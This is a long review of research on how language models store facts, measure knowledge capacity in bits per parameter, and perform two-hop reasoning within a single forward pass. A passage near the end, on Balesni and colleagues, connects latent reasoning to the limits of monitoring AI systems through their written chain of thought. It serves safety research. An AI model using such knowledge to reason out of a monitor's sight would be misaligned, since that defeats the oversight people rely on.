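| Luckier major | 50.5% | 53.9% | 55.0% | 99.6% |
| Difference between scores | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 98.4% |

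The last column shows that the model could learn the scores, since it could use the score for communications once it had written "communications". It failed when it had to get from Anya to her major and then to the major's score without writing anything in between. This is a two-hop question, with the major as the bridge entity. Training with the facts written out didn't teach the model to answer without writing them.

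The model's accuracy with a chain of thought depended almost entirely on whether it wrote the right fact. After fine-tuning on 10,000 people, it named the birth month correctly 91.0% of the time. If it always classified correct months correctly as even or odd, and guessed when it had the month wrong, it would answer 95.5% of the questions correctly. Its actual accuracy was 94.2%.

The fourth use is inverse search, where the question lists the attributes and asks for the name. Accuracy on people outside the fine-tuning set was close to zero, even when the question gave all six attributes and asked only for a first name. Neither varied wording nor mixing questions into pretraining helped. The model improved only if the biographies put some attributes before the name. This fits the way language models learn, because a model that always sees the name first is trained to predict attributes from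 the name and never the name from attributes. Another group found the same effect at about the same time and called it the reversal curse.

Allen-Zhu and Li saw signs of both problems in GPT-4 in 2023. It correctly identified which of two celebrities was born earlier 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, but only 52.3% of the time for those born between 1900 and 1910. It also produced the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. With Bible verses, it could find the preceding verse by writing out the verse number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with that number.

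They conclude that these weaknesses are inherent to generative language models and hard to overcome by making the models larger. For inverse search, the evidence from their own setting is strong, since models of every size failed with every kind of training they tried. For the other tasks, the claim is too broad. The model learned to judge even and odd months correctly 95.3% of the time without writing anything down, although it needed examples about thousands of people to learn a rule about twelve months. Accuracy at comparing majors stayed close to guessing even with 2.5 million training examples and a model 5.5 times as large, but that larger model is still small by present standards.

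### Counting the bits in a biography

In Part 3.3, Allen-Zhu and Li measure how many such facts a model can hold, in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, so picking one of n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits. They can count the bits exactly because every attribute comes from a list of known length.

A birth date has 12 possible months, 28 possible days and 200 possible years (1900 to 2099). The month takes log₂ 12 = 3.58 bits, the day 4.81 and the year 7.64, for a total of 16.04. The other attributes work the same way:

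| Attribute | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The work city adds no information because the employer already determines it. The model also has to store which names appear in the dataset. There are 160 million possible names, so with 100,000 people this takes about log₂(160,000,000 / 100,000) = 10.6 bits per person. In total, the dataset contains about 5.8 million bits.

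A model may know a fact only partly, and the measurement takes this into account. Suppose it has narrowed a birth date down to four equally likely options. Settling the choice between them would take two more bits, so the model has stored 14.04 of the 16.04. In general, a loss of p on a fact (computed with natural logarithms) leaves the equivalent of eᵖ options open. The capacity ratio, in bits per parameter, is then

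R = [N log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P

where N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names, S₀ the number of possible combinations of attributes, p₁ and p₂ the average losses on names and attributes, and P the number of parameters. Only the tokens of the names and attributes count. Knowing that "She spent her early years in" is a likely phrase earns the model nothing.

They trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on invented biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. When training presented each fact 1,000 times, the best models at each size stored at least 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth and width, and none exceeded 2.3. When the facts amounted to less than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned nearly all of them. The ratio was about the same for the Llama and Mistral designs, and even for networks without MLPs, so attention can store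 facts too. At this ratio, about three million parameters are enough for the 100,000 people in Part 3.1. The model there was more than twenty times that size, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain its failure.

Allen-Zhu and Li also compressed their trained models by storing each parameter less precisely. At 8 bits per parameter, the models still held 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, but at 4 bits they held only about 0.7.

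### Repetition and junk data

The figure of 2 bits per parameter depends on frequent repetition. With 100 exposures per fact, capacity was about 1 bit. An exposure is one appearance of the fact in any wording, so a single pass over the web can provide thousands of exposures to a well-known fact and very few to an obscure one.

Junk data did far more damage. Allen-Zhu and Li took seven eighths of the training text from biographies of 100 million other people, so many that most of them never came up during training. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model's capacity for useful facts fell to a twentieth of what it was without junk. With 300 exposures it reached a third of that no-junk level, and with 1,000 about 77%. The junk must have slowed the learning of useful facts rather than used up space, because the model learned almost nothing about the junk people. Junk about only 1,000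 people, which was repeated constantly, did no harm.

Starting every useful biography with the same special token reduced the damage at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, even with no explanation of what the token meant. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that developers could get the same benefit by putting the domain name, such as wikipedia.org, at the start of each web page, because the model would learn by itself which sites contain useful facts. The experiment makes this plausible, but its useful and useless texts are much easier to separate than those on the web, where most sites contain some of each.

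In these experiments, all useful facts were equally common. In *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the same setup but made a few people very common in the training text and most people rare, as on the web. Small models learned only the most common people, and larger ones added progressively rarer ones. Each model failed to learn facts below a certain frequency and made up answers about them, even after sufficient training. A model can therefore be wrong about something that appears many times in its training text, because more common facts fill its limited capacity first.

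Allen-Zhu and Li predict that a well-trained model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. The 14 billion figure is a direct extrapolation, but the comparison is much less certain because it depends on their belief that 20.5 billion words of such text contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. The model would also have to be trained on each fact about 1,000 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a very different estimate by Lu and colleagues (2024), that memorizing all the facts in the database Wikidata would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data. The two estimates don't contradict each other, because they cover different facts and different amounts of training, but neither is a reliable guide to how large a real model would need to be.

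### A second estimate of capacity

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that GPT-style models can memorize about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. To measure memorization, they took the total information in the sequences and subtracted the bits still needed to encode them using the trained model. As the dataset grew, the memorized total rose and then leveled off at the model's capacity. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

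Both teams compute what the data contains minus what the model still gets wrong, but they measure different things. Every token in a random sequence is information, and the model only has to continue the sequence as it saw it. With the biographies, the model also has to attach the facts to names and learn English sentences in thousands of variations, which the measurement doesn't count. After fine-tuning, it can also use most of what it stored to answer questions. One would expect a lower figure for facts of this kind, although neither team tested whether these differences account for the whole gap. It makes more sense to treat the two figures as answers to different questions, how much a model can memorize and how many usable facts it can hold. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* instead treats 3.6 as a refinement of the earlier estimate and combines the two into a range of 2 to 4 bits.

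The estimates agree that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters, as Lu and colleagues also found. The two teams aren't fully independent, since both include researchers from Meta's AI laboratory, but they used different data and definitions.

Morris and colleagues then trained models on ordinary web text, which contains general patterns a model can learn. Performance on new text got worse as the amount of training text approached a model's capacity, then improved quickly once the text exceeded it. They suggest that a model without room for every text has to save space by storing what the texts have in common. They call this shift the start of grokking, but they compare models trained on different amounts of data, whereas grokking in the arithmetic experiments happens late in a single training run.

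### Rewriting text before pretraining

Based on the results in Part 3.1, Allen-Zhu and Li recommend that developers use a small language model to rewrite rare but important texts in several ways before pretraining, and that they include more questions and answers in pretraining instead of saving them all for fine-tuning. The small model doesn't need to know the facts, because they are in the text it rewrites. In Part 3.3, they tested whether the extra versions use up a model's capacity. With 40 versions of each biography, written by Llama 2, capacity stayed close to 2 bits per parameter. It was slightly lower than with the templates, probably because Llama 2 added irrelevant details.

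In *Synthesize-on-Graph*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) cite Allen-Zhu and Li for the finding that models need many repetitions to learn a fact, and use it to argue for expanding small, specialized document collections with generated text. Their method links passages from different documents that mention the same people, things or concepts, and has a language model write new text connecting them. They report that it did better than the previous best method on questions that require several documents, and about as well on reading comprehension.

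NVIDIA applied rewriting on a much larger scale. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, built a training set of 6.3 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A language model with 12 billion parameters produced 1.9 trillion of these tokens by rewriting existing pages. It rewrote poorly written pages in the style of Wikipedia. It condensed good pages, listed their facts, and wrote questions and answers about them, which the team added to the end of the original passage.

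Su and colleagues give different reasons for rewriting than Allen-Zhu and Li do. They wanted to remove errors from bad pages and get more distinct text out of good ones, because repeating the same text more than about four times brings little benefit. They credit the method to Maini and colleagues (2024), who had found that it improved accuracy. Nemotron-CC is therefore better described as agreeing independently with the advice from the biographies than as following from it. Like Allen-Zhu and Li, Su and colleagues note that a fairly small model is enough because it only transforms the text it receives, and they include questions and answers in pretraining.

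To test the dataset, they trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, changing only the web text, which made up 73% of the total. Generated questions and answers made up almost half of their best selection. The model trained with this selection scored 59.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, while the model trained with DCLM, a leading open dataset with no rewritten text, scored 53.4%. Their averages across ten tests were 60.1% and 57.0%. Another model, trained on 15 trillion tokens, about half of them from Nemotron-CC, scored 70.3% on MMLU, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.3% after the same amount of training. But the new model did slightly worse than Llama on six of the ten tests, and its average was only half a point higher.

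These comparisons don't isolate the effect of rewriting, because Su and colleagues also changed how they selected and filtered pages. In separate tests, they report that rewriting improved results. Some of the gain on MMLU may also come from practice with the format, since some of the generated questions are multiple-choice. A higher benchmark score doesn't show that the model has attached facts to names in the way the probes detected.

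Rewriting also doesn't always work. Jiang and colleagues point to a 2023 study by Ovadia and colleagues, who continued the pretraining of Llama 2 on paraphrased Wikipedia articles and got mixed results. One possible explanation is that web text already describes many of the facts in Wikipedia in different words, so a few more paraphrases may add little, whereas the facts about Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people appeared nowhere else.

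## Multi-hop reasoning in transformers trained from scratch

Allen-Zhu and Li trained their model on two-hop questions only during fine-tuning. Given Anya's name, it couldn't produce the score of her major without first writing out the major. Other researchers train transformers on single facts and two-hop questions together from the start. Some of these models learn to combine two facts in one forward pass, but which facts they can combine depends on how each fact appeared in the training data.

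### Connected and isolated facts

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) introduced the design that most of this work uses. A program creates 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 of the relations, each linking it to another randomly chosen entity, for a total of 40,000 atomic facts. Chaining these in pairs gives 800,000 composed facts. Every entity and relation has its own arbitrary token. A two-hop question consists of three tokens, standing for, say, "Ann", "mother" and "born", and the model has to give the answer as the next token.

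The training data includes all the atomic facts, but 5% of them, picked at random, appear only on their own and never as part of a composed fact. Call these isolated facts and the other 95% connected facts. Suppose "Ann's mother is Beth" and "Beth was born in 1962" are connected, while "Carl's mother is Beth" and "Beth lives in Leeds" are isolated. These four facts allow four two-hop questions:

| Question | First hop | Second hop |
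|---|---|---|
| In what year was Ann's mother born? | Connected | Connected |
| In what year was Carl's mother born? | Isolated | Connected |
| Where does Ann's mother live? | Connected | Isolated |
| Where does Carl's mother live? | Isolated | Isolated |

None of the four questions appears in training. The one about Ann's mother's birth year is in-distribution because training questions use both of its facts in other combinations. Wang and colleagues' out-of-distribution test has only questions like the one about where Carl's mother lives, in which both facts are isolated. They didn't test the two mixed types, which later turned out to behave very differently from each other.

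In their main run, Wang and colleagues trained on about 274,000 composed facts, or 7.2 for every connected atomic fact. These were 38% of the possible composed facts that the connected atomic facts allow.

### Composition and comparison

The model, an eight-layer transformer, got more than 99% of its training facts right after about 14,000 steps. Until then, its accuracy on unseen in-distribution questions never exceeded 9.2%. It became almost perfect on them only after about 50 times as many steps. This is grokking, as on the modular addition tables. Accuracy on out-of-distribution questions showed no sign of rising even after 2 million steps. Larger models needed fewer steps but followed the same pattern.

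The delay between fitting the training data and generalizing depended on the ratio of composed to atomic facts. With 18 composed facts for each atomic one, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on unseen in-distribution questions before it had finished fitting the training data, though at that ratio training already covers about 95% of the possible in-distribution questions. When Wang and colleagues held the ratio at 9 and changed the number of entities, the delay stayed about the same, measured in passes through the data. They take this as evidence against the critical training set size that Varma and colleagues had proposed for grokking.

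The two findings are easier to reconcile than this suggests. Wang and colleagues use Varma and colleagues' argument about efficient circuits and count the facts each solution must store. In the main run, a model that memorizes everything stores about 314,000 facts, atomic and composed. A model that chains atomic facts needs at most two copies of each, or 80,000. Adding entities increases both numbers in proportion and so favors neither solution, whereas training on more of an addition table favors the rule. Stronger weight decay also shortened the delay, as the efficiency argument predicts.

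Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on comparison. They gave 1,000 entities a value for each of 20 attributes, such as age, and trained the model to say whether one entity's value was lower than, equal to or higher than another's. They isolated 10% of the atomic facts. The model again generalized only after a long delay, but it also learned to compare two entities whose values it had seen only in isolated facts. Both tasks require two stored facts, so the number of facts can't explain why composition failed.

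### Why the order of the layers matters

To find the explanation, Wang and colleagues traced how the model answers composed questions. They converted intermediate vectors into output tokens, as Baeumel and colleagues did for addition, and used activation patching to see which vectors affected the answer. For the question "Ann", "mother", "born", the trained model works as follows:

1. In the first five layers, at the token "mother", the model retrieves Ann's mother. The vector there comes to represent Beth.
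2. At the token "born", the vector still represents the relation "born" after layer 5.
3. In the last three layers, the model brings Beth and "born" together and retrieves 1962.

Before the model generalized, Beth could already be read from the vector at "mother", but replacing that vector had very little effect on the answer. The effect grew strongly during grokking. Apparently, the model learned to find the bridge entity early, while it still answered mostly from memorized combinations, and took longer to learn the second lookup.

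This also explains why the model can't answer where Carl's mother lives. It has only three layers left after it finds Beth, so those layers would have to contain the fact that Beth lives in Leeds. Storing a fact there lowers the training loss only if the fact serves as the second hop of a composed example. During training, the model needs an isolated fact only to answer direct questions, and a copy in the early layers is enough for that. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the first hop still worked on out-of-distribution questions, where the vectors after layer 5 represented the right bridge entity and relation.

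Comparison avoids the problem because neither lookup depends on the other. The model retrieves both ages in the early layers and compares them in the later ones, so a single copy of each fact is enough.

If the location of the facts is the obstacle, sharing weights between layers should remove it. Wang and colleagues gave the last four layers the same weights as the first four, so the model ran the same four layers twice and any fact stored in them was available in both rounds. Out-of-distribution accuracy rose, but much more slowly than in-distribution accuracy. Together with the result on comparison, this is good evidence that the location of the facts matters. It also fits the earlier finding that ALBERT, which repeats a single layer, handled longer LEGO chains than BERT.

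Wang and colleagues also wanted to show that knowledge stored in weights can support reasoning that is hard to do from a prompt. They made the comparison task harder by withholding some entities' values and giving only some of the comparisons between those entities and ones with known values. A small transformer trained on these facts reached 99.3%. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which received the facts as text, scored between 11.3% and 37.3%, where guessing gives 33.3%. The small transformer inferred most of the missing values during training, which is impressive, but the comparison with the language models is uneven because it trained on the facts at length, while they received thousands of them once, in a prompt. Gemini's lowest score, 11.3%, came mainly from answering that the question couldn't be decided. Both language models are also more than two years old.

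### Which of the two facts needs practice

*How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used a graph of the same size and the same ratio of 7.2, but tested all four types of question separately. The model first memorized the training data and then learned the in-distribution questions, as before. After much longer training, it also learned questions like the one about Carl's mother's birth year, where only the first fact is isolated. It never learned to say where Ann's or Carl's mother lives. Wang and colleagues' test couldn't have revealed this difference because both facts in its questions were isolated.

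In another experiment, Ye and colleagues removed every training example that used certain connected facts as the second hop. The facts still appeared on their own and as the first hop of other questions. The model then failed on the questions that needed these facts as the second hop, while its performance on the rest didn't change. Facts that appeared more often as second hops also became usable earlier. This fits the idea that the late layers need their own copy of each fact.

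They also found that a model trained only on composed facts still generalized to unseen in-distribution questions, though later than one that was also trained on the atomic facts. They explain the difference by noting that a transformer's vector at each token doesn't depend on later tokens. The vector at "mother" is therefore the same whether the question is about Ann's mother or her mother's birth year, so learning the atomic fact also shapes the vector that the two-hop question uses.

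The model succeeded with isolated first facts when 80% or 95% of the atomic facts were connected, but not when 50% or 30% were. This success also disappeared when Ye and colleagues kept the isolated facts but removed the atomic form of the connected ones. They call the success illusory because the vectors from isolated facts merely drift toward those the model has learned to use. That seems too harsh, since the model does answer questions that combine facts in new ways, though only under favorable conditions.

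Ye and colleagues' results also suggest caution in interpreting a model's intermediate vectors. Even before their model could answer unseen questions, they could read the bridge entity from layer 5 in 92.1% of cases when the first fact was connected. To test whether the model used this information, they copied the vector for Beth into a question about someone else and checked whether the model answered the rest of that question about Beth. This almost never worked before the model generalized, but worked well afterwards in the middle layers. The similarity between vectors for the same bridge entity in different questions did change along with accuracy. As with two-hop questions, the model learned three-hop questions with an isolated first fact, but not those with an isolated second or third fact.

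A larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, went through the same stages when trained on the same data, though its accuracy on questions with an isolated first fact fluctuated considerably.

### The identity bridge

There may be another obstacle besides the location of facts. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, point out that a model learns Beth as the answer to one question ("Ann", "mother") and as part of another ("Beth", "born"), but nothing in the training data requires the network to represent her similarly in both. When they replaced "Beth" in the second question with the vector that a model produces for Ann's mother, the model couldn't find the birth year.

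Their remedy, which they call an identity bridge, is to add examples in which the model sees "Beth" and has to answer "Beth". With these examples, models trained on atomic facts and no composed facts could answer two-hop questions. Out-of-distribution has a stricter meaning here: the bridge entity has never appeared in any two-hop training example. But the task is much simpler than Wang and colleagues'. People, bridge entities and answers form three separate sets, and there are between one and nine relations for the first hop and only one for the second.

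Lin and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified model in which every token has a fixed score for every possible answer. The model adds up the scores of the tokens in the question and chooses the answer with the highest total. The scores below follow an example in their proof:

| Token | Beth | Other mothers | 1962 | Other years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Beth | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
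| mother | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| born | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

These scores solve every training task. "Ann" and "mother" together give Beth a total of 1.5, more than any other answer. "Beth" and "born" give 1962 a total of 2, and "Beth" alone gives Beth a total of 2. "Ann", "mother" and "born" never appear together in training, but the model still answers correctly, because 1962 gets 1, while Beth and the other years get 0.5 and the other mothers get −0.5.

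The simplified model is right because "Ann" already raises the score of 1962. The identity bridge forces the token "Beth" to raise the scores of both Beth and 1962. "Ann" also has to raise the score of Beth, and training tends toward solutions in which tokens share the same pattern of scores, so "Ann" raises the score of 1962 half as much as "Beth" does. Lin and colleagues prove that, under a technical assumption and with enough entities, the simplified model answers every two-hop question correctly with the identity bridge and none without it.

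However, the model has learned to associate Ann directly with 1962 instead of reasoning in two steps, and Lin and colleagues call this a shortcut. With a second relation, such as "father", "Ann" would also become associated with her father's birth year, and the model couldn't choose between the two years by adding up fixed scores. Accuracy was close to perfect with one first-hop relation and fell steadily as the number rose to nine, both in the simplified model and in transformers of four designs. Smaller starting weights or stronger weight decay recovered much of the lost accuracy. They also brought the vector for "Ann", "mother" closer to the vector for "Beth", which suggests a more genuine connection between the two hops.

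### New facts after grokking

A model that has learned to chain facts should also be able to chain new ones. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* with transformers that share weights between layers, because these can learn out-of-distribution composition. They trained the model on the graph of 2,000 entities for about a million steps, until it could also combine isolated facts. Then they fine-tuned it on 2,000 new atomic facts, 8,000 old ones, and composed examples built only from the old ones.

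The model could immediately use a new fact as the first hop. When the new fact was the second hop, the model often found the right bridge entity but still failed to answer the question. To answer correctly, it needed either another long period of training or many more examples that combined the new facts with others.

The location of the facts can't easily explain this, because both hops use the same weights. The kind of mismatch Lin and colleagues describe might explain it, if the vector for Beth from the first lookup isn't close enough to the one the model uses when "Beth" is a word in the question. He and colleagues did not test this possibility. Their result shows that sharing weights makes the second hop possible, but not automatic for every fact the model learns.

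He and colleagues also asked whether the long wait is necessary. They added examples that paired each isolated fact needed for the test with a connected one, once as the first hop and once as the second, but never with another isolated fact. The model then learned the out-of-distribution questions within about 300,000 steps. Like the slowly trained model, it found the bridge entity in the middle layers, and it had the same abilities and limits with new facts. The faster learning isn't surprising given Ye and colleagues' findings, since the model now practiced using these isolated facts in both roles, but it does show that the model can find this solution without a long delay.

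When He and colleagues added the extra examples only for the second hop, the model's accuracy also rose late in training, but they couldn't read the bridge entity from its middle layers. They call this fake grokking. The missing bridge entity is weak evidence by itself, because in one of Ye and colleagues' experiments, a model was still getting better at two-hop questions when its bridge entities stopped being readable. The fine-tuning test provides stronger evidence, since He and colleagues' model memorized the new facts but couldn't combine them with old ones.

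### Changing only the training data

The most recent of these studies, *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026), trained a standard eight-layer transformer without changing its architecture, but presented every atomic fact in an additional format. "Beth lives in Leeds" normally appears as "Beth", "lives in" and the answer "Leeds". The new format adds a meaningless placeholder at the start, which moves "Beth" to the position of "mother" in a two-hop question, where Wang and colleagues had found the bridge entity. "Lives in" moves to the position of the second relation. The new examples contain no composed facts.

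With this change, the model learned to answer out-of-distribution questions in which both facts were isolated, and it eventually got all of them right. With the original training data, its accuracy stayed near zero. Venuto and Venuto then removed parts of the new data:

| Training data | Out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|
| All atomic facts in the new format, plus composed facts | Complete |
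| Only isolated facts in the new format, plus composed facts | No generalization |
| All connected and some isolated facts in the new format, plus composed facts | Partial |
| All atomic facts in the new format, no composed facts | No generalization, even in-distribution |

Placing an isolated fact in the right position therefore works only if the connected facts appear in the same format and the model learns composition from them. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the shared format links the isolated facts to those the model already knows how to use as a second hop. They report only accuracy, which fits this explanation, and didn't check where the trained model stored its facts. The new format doesn't force a model to use its late layers, since the model could also answer these examples in its early ones.

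The main experiments used a much smaller graph, with 200 entities and 20 relations, so every entity had every relation. On a graph of the original size, out-of-distribution accuracy rose but didn't reach 100% in the time allowed, and putting only some of the isolated facts in the new format produced no generalization. Venuto and Venuto expect longer training to close the gap, but they haven't tested this.

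They also tried the identity bridge on their small graph, without composed facts, and accuracy on two-hop questions stayed at zero. This graph has 20 relations that can occur at either hop, while Lin and colleagues' task has at most nine at the first hop and one at the second, so the result isn't a failed replication. It supports Lin and colleagues' own view that the bridge creates a shortcut that works only on simple tasks.

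### What depended on the original training data

Wang and colleagues concluded that transformers learn latent reasoning robustly only through grokking, in which a model generalizes long after it has fit its training data. That was true of their main dataset, but the delay shrinks as the ratio of composed to atomic facts in training rises, as they had already seen at a ratio of 18. The length of the delay is a poor predictor of how a model will answer.

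A standard transformer can extend composition to isolated facts in the first hop if most other facts are connected, and it did so in both hops on Venuto and Venuto's small graph. The claim that it can't therefore also needs qualifying, and changing the architecture is one of several remedies. Venuto and Venuto cite Kohli and colleagues (2026), who found that transformers that reuse their layers generalized to isolated facts and to longer chains than in training. The change in data has not passed a test this hard.

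The difference between the two hops has held up much better. Both standard transformers and those that share weights can use a fact more easily as the first hop than as the second, and a model that knows a fact in isolation may still be unable to use it after finding the bridge entity. The layer-order explanation accounts for this in standard transformers, and patching, weight sharing and the comparison task all support it there. It is incomplete for models that share weights, given how He and colleagues' model handled new facts.

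All of this concerns reasoning within a single forward pass. If the model writes down the bridge entity, that should remove both obstacles, because "Beth" then becomes an ordinary input token and the model can look up her city from the early layers onward. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (Yin and Wang, 2025) studies small transformers that write out such steps. In its task, each letter's value depends on the previous letter in a chain. For example, B might always be A plus 1. The training data contained only short pieces of the chains, mixed with irrelevant letters, and the test required the whole chain.

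The three-layer models rarely completed a chain when the prompt contained no worked example. Their accuracy rose sharply with one, even though their training data contained no complete chains. Without an example, they could compute each value correctly given the correct preceding steps, but they could not predict which letter came next. In this task, the models could combine facts they had learned separately if the prompt showed the order in which to use them.

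## Multi-hop reasoning in pretrained models

The researchers who trained small transformers from scratch wrote all the training data, so they knew which facts had appeared together. This is much harder to know for a model trained on web text. Suppose such a model immediately answers "Yoko Ono" when asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". It may have gone from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to his wife. But many web pages mention both "Imagine" and Yoko Ono, so the model could also have learned to link the song to her directly.

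### Removing shortcuts from natural questions

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tried to exclude such cases in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* One of their examples is the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. Because Johansson is American, her name and the answer occur together in many texts, so a model could answer correctly without knowing anything about the Olympics.

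They therefore dropped questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training, as well as questions that a model could answer by guessing a common answer or by using only part of the question. Then they counted how often a model that knew both single facts could answer the two-hop question without writing anything in between. The best models succeeded in 80% of cases when the bridge entity was a country, but in only 5% when it was a year. Some latent reasoning remained after the filtering, but it depended heavily on the type of bridge entity.

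This method depends on knowing what was in the training text, which most companies don't publish. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) point out in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that filtering documents on the scale of a pretraining corpus is notoriously difficult. The two explanations for a right answer can also both be true. When Lindsey and colleagues traced two-hop questions through Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found a direct shortcut alongside a path through the bridge entity.

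### Teaching pretrained models invented facts

Balesni and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing the facts, as Allen-Zhu and Li had done with biographies, and fine-tuning pretrained models on them. They wanted to know whether people can oversee AI systems by reading their chains of thought. If a model can't combine even two facts without writing one of them down, it would probably also have to write down the reasoning behind a complicated harmful plan.

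Their program generated 693 chains, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse's birth city. In one of them, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 chains, the training data included the two single facts and the two-hop question of where the person's spouse was born, answered once with a chain of thought and once directly, so the model could learn to combine facts. For the other 243 chains, it included only the single facts, always in separate documents, and the two-hop questions served as the test. With 30 wordings of each question, the training data came to 68,580 questions and answers.

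Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four models learned the single facts and did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, all four stayed at chance. For the two open models, they could also measure the loss on the correct city. It was about the same as the loss on a random city from the test throughout training, so these models weren't getting closer to the right answer.

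They tried two repairs on Llama. The first was based on the layer-order explanation, that the fact needed for the second hop has to be stored in later layers than the fact needed for the first. They trained only layers 0 to 12 on the facts about spouses and only layers 12 to 24 on the facts about cities, then trained all layers on the two-hop questions. The loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

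They also argue that layer order could not have been the whole problem. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance, so accuracy should be around 50%. This argument is weaker than the experiment because facts may not be spread evenly. In Wang and colleagues' small transformers, facts that appeared only on their own ended up in the early layers, which would make every pair of such facts fail.

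The second repair rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity internally. At the end of a phrase such as "Russ's spouse", the vector after layer 10 was trained either to predict the word "Hay" or to resemble the model's input vector for "Hay". The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, and its test accuracy didn't improve.

### Where the models succeeded

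Balesni and colleagues then changed where the two facts came from. These are the results for Llama 3 8B without written steps:

| Source of the two facts | Accuracy on two-hop questions |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance |
| Both invented, in the prompt | Above chance |
| First fact invented, second fact natural | About 20% |

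The same-document result is the least convincing evidence of two-hop reasoning. Balesni and colleagues suggest that when Russ and Showing occur in the same document, the model can learn to predict one directly from the other, which would be the same shortcut that makes natural questions hard to interpret. Accuracy fell as they put more facts about other people between the two sentences. With ten other chains it was back at chance, although the loss was still slightly lower than for random answers.

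When both facts are in the prompt, along with ten unrelated chains, the model doesn't need to retrieve anything from its weights. But in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu found that models of the same size, trained on a trillion tokens, could barely answer simpler questions of this kind.

The half-natural test is the most informative. Balesni and colleagues created 17 sets of about 20 facts linking fictional people to real things, such as Nadia Hassan-Virtanen to her favorite programming language, Scala. They trained Llama on these facts alone, then asked questions such as when Nadia's favorite language was released. The model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, so it combined the facts in roughly a third of the cases where it could have recalled both.

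No text linked Nadia to Scala's release date, so memorization can't explain this. There may be a small leak elsewhere in the data. In another example, Nadia was born in Finland, and her surname, Virtanen, is Finnish. If other names also hint at countries, the model could answer some of those questions without the invented fact. Surnames don't hint at programming languages, though.

Balesni and colleagues called the failure on invented facts the "two-hop curse" in an earlier version of the paper, which lacked the half-natural test. They now warn against drawing general conclusions from natural or invented facts alone. Someone who tested only natural facts might mistake memorized answers for reasoning, while testing only invented facts might lead them to conclude that language models can't reason latently at all, which would make monitoring the models' written reasoning seem safer than it is.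 They recommend testing oversight directly, by giving AI agents realistic tasks and checking whether a monitor that reads their reasoning catches misbehavior.

The experiment doesn't fully support their claim that composition works as long as one of the facts is natural, because the natural fact was always the second one.

### Facts stored in an unusable form

Balesni and colleagues suspect a mismatch like the one Lin and colleagues tried to repair with the identity bridge. When a model is fine-tuned on separate facts, the vector that leads it to output "Hay" doesn't have to work like "Hay" as an input.

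*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested a similar idea on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Shi gave the models new, false facts about entities they had already learned about. For example, a model might learn that someone is now a citizen of Japan and then be asked to name the head of state of that person's country. As in Balesni and colleagues' half-natural test, the first fact is new and the second is natural.

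With their original facts, the models answered 51% to 54% of these questions correctly without a chain of thought. After fine-tuning, they could state the new fact almost every time but answered only 30% of the two-hop questions correctly. Many of their wrong answers were the bridge entity, such as "Japan" instead of a head of state.

Shi then looked at the vector at the end of phrases such as "the country she is a citizen of". In Qwen2.5-7B, at the layer where the second lookup finishes using this vector, it was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of the questions, compared with 23% before fine-tuning. Shi replaced this vector with the one the original model computes for the new entity's name in a neutral sentence. This raised Qwen's accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions from less than 30% to about 55%. The other two models also improved, but less.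 The second lookup therefore still worked if it received the right input.

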